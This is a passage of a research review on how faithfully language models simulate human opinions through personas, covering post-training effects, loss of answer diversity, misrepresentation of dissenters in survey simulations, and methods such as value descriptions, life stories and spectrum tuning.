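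The axis also seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to the corresponding base models, which then described themselves more often as supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants. Post-training apparently builds the Assistant largely from the kinds of helpful people the base model had already learned to imitate.

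Roles equally far from the Assistant can differ in how objectionable they are. Angels and demons are about the same distance away, but models gave more harmful answers when playing demons. If the Assistant's influence causes the failure, models should portray an angel about as unfaithfully as a demon. If a penalty on content causes it, mainly the demon's portrayal should suffer. Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers rather than fidelity, so their results don't show which mechanism is responsible.

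### More than a mask

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight post-trained models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, and recorded how the models represented thousands of common words. The models' underlying associations changed a great deal with the persona, which suggests that a persona is more than a thin layer over the Assistant.

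In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative was almost uncorrelated with whether it leaned good or bad (r = 0.02). Liberal-leaning words tended to lean good under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as did conservative-leaning words under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). Relations between other concepts also changed, with "hard" moving closer to "good" and "strong" under the conservative persona, for example.

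The researchers then trained two simple word models from scratch, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The word models differed in similar ways to the two personas, with an average correlation of 0.64 across the eight language models. A one-sentence instruction thus seems to bring up a whole partisan way of relating concepts, which is evidence against the idea that the personas are superficial.

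The results from Kozlowski and colleagues also suggest why incongruous personas are difficult. Campaign emails and political podcasts are written by and for committed partisans. If "liberal" evokes associations like those partisans' in a model, a clause about supporting a larger military has to counteract many of them at once. This is an inference, because the study didn't test personas with mixed views.

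Some defaults persisted after the persona changed. Llama rarely denied that climate change is real when given a conservative persona, though this needn't be an error, since many conservatives accept climate change. A classifier trained to detect truth from the model's internal activity also still rated many conservative claims as untrue. All eight models were post-trained, so comparing them with their base versions would show whether post-training weakened or strengthened the reorganisation.

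### Base models emulate better

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made that kind of comparison for survey answers. They gave three base models and their post-trained versions 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered for the general public and for six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and very conservative people.

For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and a language model matched these to the survey's four options. For estimation, the models predicted the percentages directly. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column gives the average difference between the emulated groups as a multiple of the difference between the real ones.

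| Model | Emulation error | Estimation error | Size of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 | 2.06 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also more accurately reproduced which groups differ most from each other.

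After post-training, these models' estimates of what groups think mostly improved, but the models had trouble reproducing that knowledge one person at a time. Their answers also shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' answers did. This repetition persisted even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had set a high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random.

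The base models' advantage is less impressive than it looks, because a uniform guess would have had an average error of 0.271, about the same as theirs. They did clearly better than the guess only on a measure that gives credit for near misses. A model that reproduced each group perfectly but ignored the group label 30% of the time would also shrink the differences between groups to 70% of their true size, so the compression may simply be the result of models not always using the label.

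The wording of the prompts could account for some of the doubling. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." Post-trained models were told to generate the response that a person with this attribute would give. If that means the typical Democratic answer, then repeating it 100 times is correct. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models still did worse than the base models when the prompt was for the general public and included an explicit instruction to reflect the full range of American opinion.

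In all three pairs, post-training also raised the error more for very conservative people than for very liberal people. With Qwen, the error rose from 0.284 to 0.597 for the conservatives and from 0.273 to 0.400 for the liberals. A penalty on conservative content could cause this, but so could a caricature of conservatives. The error is unsigned, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may perform a "second-order simulation", in which the Assistant imagines a Democrat instead of the model continuing a Democrat's words. They acknowledge a simpler possibility that their data can't distinguish from this one, which is that post-training makes all output less varied, without the Assistant imagining anyone.

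### Why SimBench gives a different picture

The best simulators on SimBench, the benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, are all instruction-tuned, which seems at first to contradict these results. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were, measured by normalized entropy from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split).

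Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, with a correlation of −0.942 between disagreement and the average improvement. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, and the base models scored higher on the most divided questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. Pre-training heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something people write, so the model has to cover rare opinions as well as common ones. RLHF evaluates only the answers the model produces, so a model can concentrate on one highly rated answer and drop the others with little penalty.

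They also split the total effect of instruction tuning, a gain of 4.72 points, into two parts. Tuned models gave less varied distributions, which lowered the total by 1.74 points (the indirect effect). Everything else about instruction tuning added 6.46 points (the direct effect), which they attribute mainly to models following the prompt better.

Much of the apparent conflict with *Emulate or Estimate?* comes from how answers were collected. Hu and colleagues read answer probabilities from base models, which is close to emulation, but asked instruction-tuned models for percentages, which is estimation, so each type of model did the task it was better at. When they instead read answer probabilities from several instruction-tuned models, every one did much worse, and many scored below zero.

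The data from *Emulate or Estimate?* allow the same mixed comparison, between base emulation and post-trained estimation. The post-trained model has a lower error at 14 billion parameters (0.213 against 0.263) and at 32 billion (0.185 against 0.274), but a higher one at 7 billion (0.285 against 0.248). SimBench shows a similar pattern, with instruction-tuned models generally doing better than base models above 10 billion parameters and often doing worse below that, so the two studies agree when compared on the same tasks.

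The base and tuned models in SimBench differ in both their training and how their answers were collected, so the collection method may account for some of the 6.46-point difference. The base models may also do better on divided questions without capturing anything about people's opinions, because a model that spreads its probability evenly will do well whenever people are evenly split.

SimBench contains a fairer test of preference training because it includes several stages of the OLMo 2 models. All the stages after the base model used stated percentages.

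| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points, but raised the 13B model's by 30 and the 32B model's by 8.5. Preference training therefore didn't consistently damage estimation. The drop from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret, because the method of collecting answers also changed between the two.

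### Where variety disappears

Researchers have tracked one part of the failure, loss of variety, from one training stage to the next. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7B models of the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released every intermediate version. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and questions about contested values, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

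| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full sequences, most of the loss came at instruction tuning, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues think the data matters more than the method. The Think model learned from the output of only two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. The stages aren't fully independent, because the developers started the Instruct model from the Think model's SFT version.

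Telling the Think model to answer without reasoning didn't restore its diversity. On questions about contested values, the model lost 78% of its diversity over the whole of training. A simulated population needs this diversity, but varied answers can all be out of character, so the study doesn't measure steerability.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) studies something a little closer to personas. It sorts advice from Olmo 3 7B models into characters such as the Healer. When one language model judged the advice, the effective number of characters fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the final one. However, the decline depended on which language model was the judge, and the base model received its prompts in a different format from the others.

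Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may also weaken personas, even though it doesn't rely on preference judgments. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained this way solve problems more reliably across personas but can be less faithful to the persona they are given. Some of the evidence compares model families that also differ in other ways, so the training may not be the only cause. If it does weaken personas, that would help explain why OpenAI's o1 got 99% of the problems right while playing a weak mathematics student.

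### Different causes for different failures

Learned stereotypes best explain why models are hard to steer toward incongruous views. Preference training is a less likely cause, because a rater would have no reason to penalise what a liberal hawk says. In measurements from 2024, the gap in steerability between congruous and incongruous views tended to grow with the difference in opinion between the real groups, but it hardly depended on the training method.

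Post-training may still strengthen the stereotypes. If it exaggerates group differences, the model might treat a view held by 20% of a group as if only 5% held it. In the Bayes illustration, the model would then voice the view 40% of the time instead of 76%, and it would need a likelihood ratio of about 60 instead of 12.6 to get back to 76%. Post-training also teaches models to follow prompts more closely, which raises the ratio. The two effects could roughly cancel, which would explain why different training methods left such similar gaps. No study has measured both effects in the same model.

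Stereotypes explain much less of the failure with objectionable views. A young man who believes in wifely obedience is congruous, so his group label should help the model portray him. Penalised content and the Assistant's influence both predict a milder answer, and current evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The Moral RolePlay results fit the Assistant explanation slightly better, because scores dropped most for the egoists, who are quite unlike a helpful assistant. The two explanations also overlap, since developers create the Assistant partly by rewarding and penalising content.

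There is little evidence that preference training specifically causes the failure. The most direct evidence comes from a single model that Jun and colleagues followed through its training stages. Published results don't yet show whether a developer should change the preference data or the instruction-tuning data.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have followed a single model from its base version through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning while testing it on both incongruous and objectionable personas. The Olmo 3 models would allow it. Researchers could give every version the same four kinds of persona: congruous or incongruous, with an acceptable or an objectionable view. The mechanisms predict different results:

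| Mechanism | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned stereotypes | Incongruity gap already present | Gap changes with attention to the prompt | No consistent further change |
| Penalised content | No special trouble with objectionable views | Some softening if the examples avoid such views | More softening, unless judges reward fidelity |
| Assistant's influence | No Assistant to show through | Trouble with any character unlike the Assistant, including harmless ones | Same trouble, possibly worse |

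A base model can't reliably follow chat instructions, so it needs something like the interview that Grief-Albert and colleagues used. Post-trained models should do the test in both the interview and chat formats. Marks and colleagues observe that such models write much like base models when there is no chat format, so using only the interview could remove the effect under study. The difference between the results in the two formats would also measure the Assistant's influence.

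Comparing released versions would still mix the effect of each method with the effect of the data its developers used. To isolate preference training, researchers could start two DPO runs from the same instruction-tuned model, with the same prompts and answer pairs. Judges would choose the answer that portrays the requested person more accurately in one run and the more agreeable answer in the other. If only the second run produced softening, the cause would be what the judges rewarded, and developers could correct it without giving up preference training.

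## What does the failure do to simulations of people who dissent?

A dissenter here is someone who holds a minority view within their own group, such as a liberal who wants a larger military. A simulation can produce roughly the right number of dissenters while giving many individuals the wrong view. It can also omit a small minority, or assign the minority's view to people who don't hold it.

### Correct totals, wrong people

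Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 liberals, of whom 300 hold a dissenting view. In the 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, models took the requested side in 75.9% of statements for incongruous political personas and 92.5% for congruous ones. If those rates applied to people, the simulation would give 24.1% of dissenters the group's usual view and 7.5% of conformists the dissenting one. The table shows the results for this population and for one with only 100 dissenters.

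| | 300 dissenters | 100 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters given the right view | 228 | 76 |
| Dissenters given the group's view | 72 | 24 |
| Conformists given the dissenting view | 53 | 68 |
| Dissent the simulation reports | 28% | 14% |
| Apparent dissenters who are really conformists | 19% | 47% |

With 300 dissenters, the simulated total for dissent is only two points too low, even though the simulation assigns the wrong view to about 125 people. With 100 dissenters, the simulation overstates dissent, and nearly half of the people it presents as dissenters are conformists.

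If the true share of dissenters is $p$, the reported share is

$$\hat p = 0.759\,p + 0.075\,(1-p) = 0.075 + 0.684\,p$$

The two shares are equal when $p$ is about 24%. The simulation overstates dissent when $p$ is lower and understates it when $p$ is higher. A model that tends to revert to stereotypes can therefore make dissent look *more* common than it is. The formula also shrinks differences. If 10% of liberals dissent in one state and 40% in another, the simulation gives 14% and 35%.

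The errors do more damage when the dissenters are the subject of the research. Suppose that 80% of the 100 real dissenters have a relative in the armed forces, compared with 20% of the conformists, and that the model's errors are unrelated to whether a person has such a relative. The figure would then be 52% among the simulated dissenters and 22% among the simulated conformists, so the simulation would show half the real difference.

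A simulation can also have high overall accuracy and still misrepresent dissenters. In the population with 100 dissenters, the simulation gives the right view to 91% of people, but one that made everyone a conformist would score 90%.

The example treats each simulated person as a single statement, because the two rates are shares of generated statements, not of people. It also applies the rates equally to everyone, although they are averages over seven older models and many political stances. Finally, it assumes that the dissenting view is more common outside the group, that no model refuses, and that the prompt states each person's view. Survey simulations usually leave that view out, and a model that has to infer it would probably misplace more dissenters.

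Errors within groups similarly cancel out in predictions of real survey data. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had language models predict answers to 30 policy questions from a 2021 American survey of more than 17,000 people. Gemini 2.0 Flash's median error in a policy's overall support was 6.7 percentage points, but its median error was 11.8 points among Democrats, 15.2 among independents and 24.8 among Republicans. It got 28% of individual answers wrong. The models relied heavily on party, which would make unusual partisans hard to predict.

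The same paper argues that models do worse on rarer groups, such as Black Republicans, but its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo support this only partly. The median error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27.3 points) than for all Republicans (29.0). However, the model apparently identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only half the issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans.

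Pew Research Center's test of synthetic surveys also found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). On those questions, the simulations included almost no dissenters.

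### A minority that vanishes or multiplies

The choice of model can determine whether a small minority appears in a simulation at all. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models received each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party.

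On one question, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that none would, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. On the five-point answer scale, Claude's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, so it probably predicted scepticism from many Republicans who accept vaccines. The two parties' actual answers differed by only 0.64 points on average.

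Gemini 3 Flash's average answer was off by only 0.05 points, so it would have passed a check of the average. But it put 63% of people in a single category, and its error was about twice as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

### Matching individuals and matching the population

Researchers often try to fix such errors by rewriting the prompt. Huang and Lee compared six prompts. Each described the person either in casual sentences ("You are a...") or as a formal survey record, and put party first, last or in the middle. They scored agreement with individuals by weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. They scored fit to the population by the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers, where lower is better.

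The table shows the effect of changing the casual prompt to a formal one, with party still listed last. The question used a three-point scale to measure people's confidence in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety.

| Model | Change in agreement (kappa) | Change in distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.057 | −0.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.078 | +0.038 |
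| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.039 | −0.088 |

With Claude, the formal prompt improved agreement with individuals but moved the simulated population further from the real one. The distance grew by 0.038, about a tenth of the model's original distance of 0.37, and this increase narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The average increase over all three positions of party (+0.036) remained significant after that correction, and two other formal wordings produced the same shift.

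Part of the explanation is the way kappa works. With these weights,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{D}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions and $D$ is the error one would expect if predictions and answers were unrelated. $D$ grows when the predictions are more spread out. Suppose that MSE is 0.60 and $D$ is 1.00, which gives a kappa of 0.40. If a new prompt pushes the predictions toward the ends of the scale, MSE might rise to 0.66 and $D$ to 1.20. Kappa then rises to 0.45, even though the errors have grown.

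This happened in 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, including Claude's average over the three party positions. A prompt that makes partisans more extreme can therefore look like an improvement, even if it moves dissenters further from their real views.

The conflict was the exception. Across both questions, 15 of the 17 clear changes in distance were improvements. The study shows that individual agreement and population fit need separate checks, but it tested only two questions and 340 people, too few to show how often the two conflict.

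A simulation can also match the population better while matching individuals worse. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, sampled 100 people from the World Values Survey and had three models answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion as those people. They compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and their own method, ClaimSim, in which the model writes several opinions that might go with each of the person's characteristics, summarises where those opinions conflict, and then answers.

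With GPT-4o-mini, ClaimSim reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers about gender from 0.56 with direct answers to 0.47, but accuracy on individuals fell from 40% to 30%. On politics, accuracy was 41% with either method, but ClaimSim increased the distance from 0.63 to 0.96.

No method predicted individuals well. Accuracy on the gender and politics questions ranged from 29% to 42%, which Yu and colleagues describe as slightly better than chance. One man born in the 1970s had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. With step-by-step reasoning, the model predicted that he would strongly disagree, on the grounds that he valued education equally for both.

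ClaimSim only partly helped with this man. One of the opinions it wrote for men favoured boys, but the model set that opinion aside and still disagreed. For half of the survey questions, the model wrote opinions on only one side, whatever the person's characteristics, such as always supporting video surveillance in public places. Yu and colleagues blame RLHF for these fixed viewpoints, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

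### Dissenters lost before the survey starts

Dissenters can disappear even earlier, when a language model writes the personas. Census data provide basic facts such as age and race but not tastes or beliefs, so some researchers have a model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas and six open models.

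The starting personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. A model then produced three more versions, each with more added material. The first added facts from fixed lists, such as income and occupation, the second added open-ended details, such as political views and hobbies, and the third was a free description of the person.

In simulations of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. The more of each persona the model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

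The drift also appeared outside elections. As personas gained more model-written detail, they increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The descriptions also became more positive. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship.

This failure differs from poor steerability, because a model could follow all these personas faithfully and still get the election wrong. If the model writing the personas rarely invents a resentful or conservative person, later instructions to stay in character can't make up for that. Details from real people may not have this effect, since Li and colleagues tested only details that a model had invented. The direction of the skew also varies by model, and Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

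### Opinions that nobody has recorded

Some users want to know what a person would think after learning more or reflecting for longer. Such a simulation is harder to check because the person hasn't given that answer and may never do so. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with the questions about cars and films. They could see that the personas' preferences changed, but they couldn't measure which version was closest to the truth because they had no human answers for comparison.

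*Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) makes a related distinction between predicting a countable outcome, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, and estimating a vague psychological quantity. Election results eventually correct a bad forecast, but there is no such check on an estimate of what a voter would have thought after a month of study.

Reversion and softening are also easy to mistake for the effects of reflection, because reflection is expected to change people's minds. A simulated liberal hawk might read a long briefing on defence and then favour a smaller military. She may have found the arguments persuasive, or the model may have returned to the usual liberal view. If her new opinion is moderate and well qualified, it looks even more like the result of careful thought.

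In the worked example, the model gives 24.1% of dissenters their group's usual view. At that rate, a simulation of 100 dissenters could show about 24 apparent converts even if reflection would change none of their minds.

Researchers' controls for simulated discussions can catch some of this. If 24 of the same people still "convert" without the briefing, or after reading irrelevant text as in the experiment by Wali and Tayyab, the briefing's content didn't cause the change. Records of real people's opinions before and after a deliberation provide a partial test of the method, but they don't show whether it works for other topics or longer periods of reflection.

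Even a recorded answer is a limited guide to what someone would conclude. Huang and Lee point out that people may hold conflicting considerations, while a survey records a single response at one moment. In their data, 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models gave that answer at most 5% of the time. Some of those people may have had no opinion yet, and a simulation that starts by assigning them one can't show how they would have formed it.

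### Checks a careful user can run

The most direct check is to give the model some of a person's survey answers, withhold others, and compare the model's predictions with the ones withheld. The withheld answers should include some that are unusual for the person's group, because a model can predict the typical ones from the group label alone.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. It tested digital twins, which simulate particular people using detailed information about them. The twins were about 75% accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers. They were also no more accurate than personas based on demographics alone.

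People don't always repeat their answers, so 100% agreement isn't a fair target. Shor and colleagues describe a method by Park and colleagues, who ask people the same questions again two weeks later and divide the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. A model that matches 60% of someone's answers would score 75% if that person repeats 80% of them.

A simulation should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as giving every group the survey's average answer. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that this average was more accurate than three leading models' answers for demographic groups in the United States and Canada. Another alternative is an ordinary regression on the same personal details, which matched individuals better than the language models did in four of Huang and Lee's six comparisons.

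Studies should report accuracy for dissenters separately, giving both the share of real dissenters whom the simulation gets right and the share of simulated dissenters who dissent in reality. In the worked example with 100 dissenters, these are 76% and 53%, which are far more informative than the overall accuracy of 91%.

Small pilot surveys rarely include enough dissenters to measure a model's error rate on them. Of the 340 people in the vaccine study, only about 14 disagreed that vaccines are safe. If a model got 3 of those 14 wrong, its true error rate on dissenters could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 51%. Researchers should therefore recruit extra dissenters for a pilot, then give their answers less weight when calculating totals.

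Huang and Lee also recommend keeping the answers used to choose a prompt separate from those used to test it. Otherwise a prompt can look good because it happens to suit those people. The test needs repeating when a model changes, and perhaps even when the model's name stays the same. When Huang and Lee reran the same prompts one to two months later, individual agreement barely changed, but some predicted distributions shifted.

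Reported refusal rates for each kind of persona should also include replies that the software discarded or requested again. Huang and Lee report a valid answer for every person, but their software retried empty replies from some models. Liu and colleagues filtered out statements that were too short or incomplete. Neither practice is unreasonable, but each can hide a failure that mostly affects dissenters. If a simulation of 1,000 people had 20 refusals, all from a group of 100 dissenters, the overall refusal rate would be only 2%, but a fifth of the dissenters would be missing.

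## What improves steerability, and what limits should it have?

Richer descriptions, life stories, training on human answers and a record of beliefs kept outside the model can make simulated people more faithful, usually by a modest amount. Most of the evidence comes from comparing simulations with whole populations, so it doesn't show how well these methods portray dissenters. Some limits on steering are easy to defend, such as withholding instructions for causing serious harm. Limits on persuasion are harder to apply because the same speech can be used in a novel or a covert campaign.

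### Describing values instead of groups

Models seem to make the worst use of the labels that reveal most about a person's opinions. Hu and colleagues had five leading models simulate specific groups on questions where groups differ, then compared their scores with those for simulating the general population on the same questions. Scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 lower for political groups, but only 1.2 lower for men and women.

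Conveying the same label differently helps a little and takes no extra effort. Lutz and colleagues found fewer stereotyped self-descriptions when the prompt gave race and gender as answers in a short interview, or implied them with a title and surname. With OLMo 2 32B, 98.8% of Hispanic personas' self-descriptions were in another language when an explicit prompt described the person in the third person, compared with 0% when the prompt used the interview format. The match with human opinions improved less. For the best-matching model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from human answers fell from 0.14 with "You are a..." to 0.12 with the interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Using surnames didn't reduce that distance, and models sometimes misidentified surnames common among Black Americans as French.

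Debevc and colleagues cite that study as evidence that detailed, value-laden descriptions help with incongruous responses, but it varied only how the prompt conveyed race and gender. Their own experiment tests this more directly. Longer political descriptions typically moved the larger models further toward the economic extremes than short labels did, but had no effect on models below 8 billion parameters. A larger shift isn't necessarily more accurate, and the authoritarian-left persona remained the hardest to elicit.

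Political personas also made the same models less accurate at a task unrelated to simulation, judging whether the sentiment toward each of 30 topics was positive or negative. Ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist persona lowered it by about 3.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) replaced demographic labels with values in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They turned each of real people's answers to World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as religion and authority, into a short description. A model received one person's descriptions at a time and answered other survey questions. Averaging these answers over many people gave a prediction for their country.

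Across 12 models and ten countries, these descriptions generally predicted national averages better than demographic details did. They also worked better than listing the person's raw survey answers as examples. The improvement was largest for countries that are poorly represented in training text, such as Ghana. The descriptions are promising for incongruous personas because the model no longer has to infer someone's values from their group. But Abels and colleagues tested only national averages, and they caution that predicting averages more accurately doesn't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

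The simulated answers were still too uniform, so the researchers added a correction. Raising the temperature $T$ spreads out a model's answers, but it also drags their average toward the middle of the scale. A second term restores the average:

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$, $r_k$ is that answer's position on the scale, and $q_k$ is the corrected probability. $\beta$ is set to keep the average unchanged. The table shows an invented example with $T=2$.

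| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.84 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.4% | 10.9% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 17.2% | 3.58 |
| With the average restored | 2.7% | 7.0% | 17.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 3.84 |

The correction brought the spread of answers much closer to the human one, but setting $T$ requires human answers to other questions. The correction also doesn't show which people should hold the minority views it adds, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to interview the dissenters.

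### Life stories for base models

Base models emulate individuals better than assistant models do, but they need a text to continue. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses autobiographies for this. The researchers generated about 10,000 of them by prompting language models with "Tell me about yourself". One narrator, in their sixties, remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent grocery money on roses at 29 cents a stem. Such details convey far more about how the narrator might see the world than a label such as "low income" does.

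The stories don't always mention age or party, so the researchers asked each narrator demographic questions several times and recorded how often they gave each answer. To match stories to real survey respondents, they multiplied the probabilities that a narrator had each of the respondent's traits. A narrator who is 90% likely to be a Republican and 60% likely to be over 65 would score $0.9\times0.6=0.54$ as a match for an older Republican. They then placed the matched story and the respondent's demographics before the survey questions.

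This method improved the match with human answers by up to 18% on three Pew surveys, and a measure of consistency across questions by up to 27%. Moon and colleagues consider instruction-tuned models completely unsuitable for it, because these models write short, evasive stories and then answer too positively.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the stories by having base models answer a series of oral-history questions. A second model rejected any answer that contradicted an earlier one or included irrelevant text. This produced about 41,000 interviews.

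The test was whether simulated partisans view the two parties as real partisans do. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate it on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table lists the gap for Democrats and the distance between simulated and human answers.

| Persona given as | Mistral Small, gap | Mistral Small, distance | Llama 3.1 70B, gap | Llama 3.1 70B, distance |
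|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of demographic answers | 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.23 | 0.209 |
| Second-person description | 0.44 | 0.154 | 0.28 | 0.167 |
| Short life story | 1.00 | 0.103 | 0.38 | 0.137 |
| Interview | 1.02 | 0.080 | 0.76 | 0.102 |
| Real people | 1.63 | – | 1.63 | – |

The interviews cut the distance by about half compared with the list, though the simulated gap was still much smaller than the human one. The paper's headline improvement of 87% is its best case, and on some measures the short stories did better. Rejecting contradictory answers also helped, reducing the distance in one test by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

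Kang and colleagues also tried a GPT-4o agent that answered after reading expert-style reflections on each person. Its gap of 1.26 was closer to the human figure, but its simulated people varied too little within each group. Relative to that variation, the gap was 3.6, compared with 2.2 among real people.

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned the approach into a web platform with 35,000 life stories. On three Pew surveys, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were 23% to 37% closer to human answers when it was given life stories than when it was given the better of two demographic lists. Even with life stories, the distance was 1.7 to 2.6 times the study's human benchmark.

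Life stories require long prompts and work best with base models, which many companies don't release. Language models also write the stories, and Li and colleagues found that model-written detail moved simulated electorates to the left. Researchers therefore need to check every new pool of stories against real results. None of these studies separately scored people with unusual views. Matching by demographics can find a story told by a liberal, but if that liberal is supposed to want a larger military, the researcher still has to find or add that view.

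### Training on what people answered

Training models on human behaviour has had mixed results. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 16.56. Both did better than the base model.

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to reproduce disagreement. Most of SimBench is unlike a laboratory experiment, so Centaur's low score partly reflects how poorly its training transferred. Training on data closer to the task can work better. When Chuang and colleagues trained a small model on human discussions, its simulated groups lost about as much disagreement as real groups did.

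*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of post-training designed to preserve varied answers. Each training example describes a task, then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. The data cover more than 90 tasks.

The method uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real answer. Suppose 70% of people answer yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of

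$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3\approx0.61$$

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because every "no" adds a large loss. Loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions, so training does not push the model to drop the minority answer.

For each of three models, the researchers compared their version with the base and instruction-tuned versions. In the first test, the models predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey after seeing up to 21 of that person's other answers. The second test measured the divergence between the models' answers and those of national populations, where 0 is a perfect match.

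| Model | Version | Individual answers correct | Divergence from populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 42.1% | 0.094 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 0.270 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 41.1% | 0.088 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 0.274 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 41.6% | 0.108 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 0.163 |
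| | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 0.091 |

Spectrum tuning made large gains only over instruction-tuned models, and only in predictions for populations. Predictions for individuals improved by 2 to 4 points over those models and by even less over base models. But spectrum-tuned models are easier to use than base models because they can produce suitable output from a description alone. When asked for 100 outputs, Gemma gave about 40 distinct valid ones after spectrum tuning and 6 after instruction tuning.

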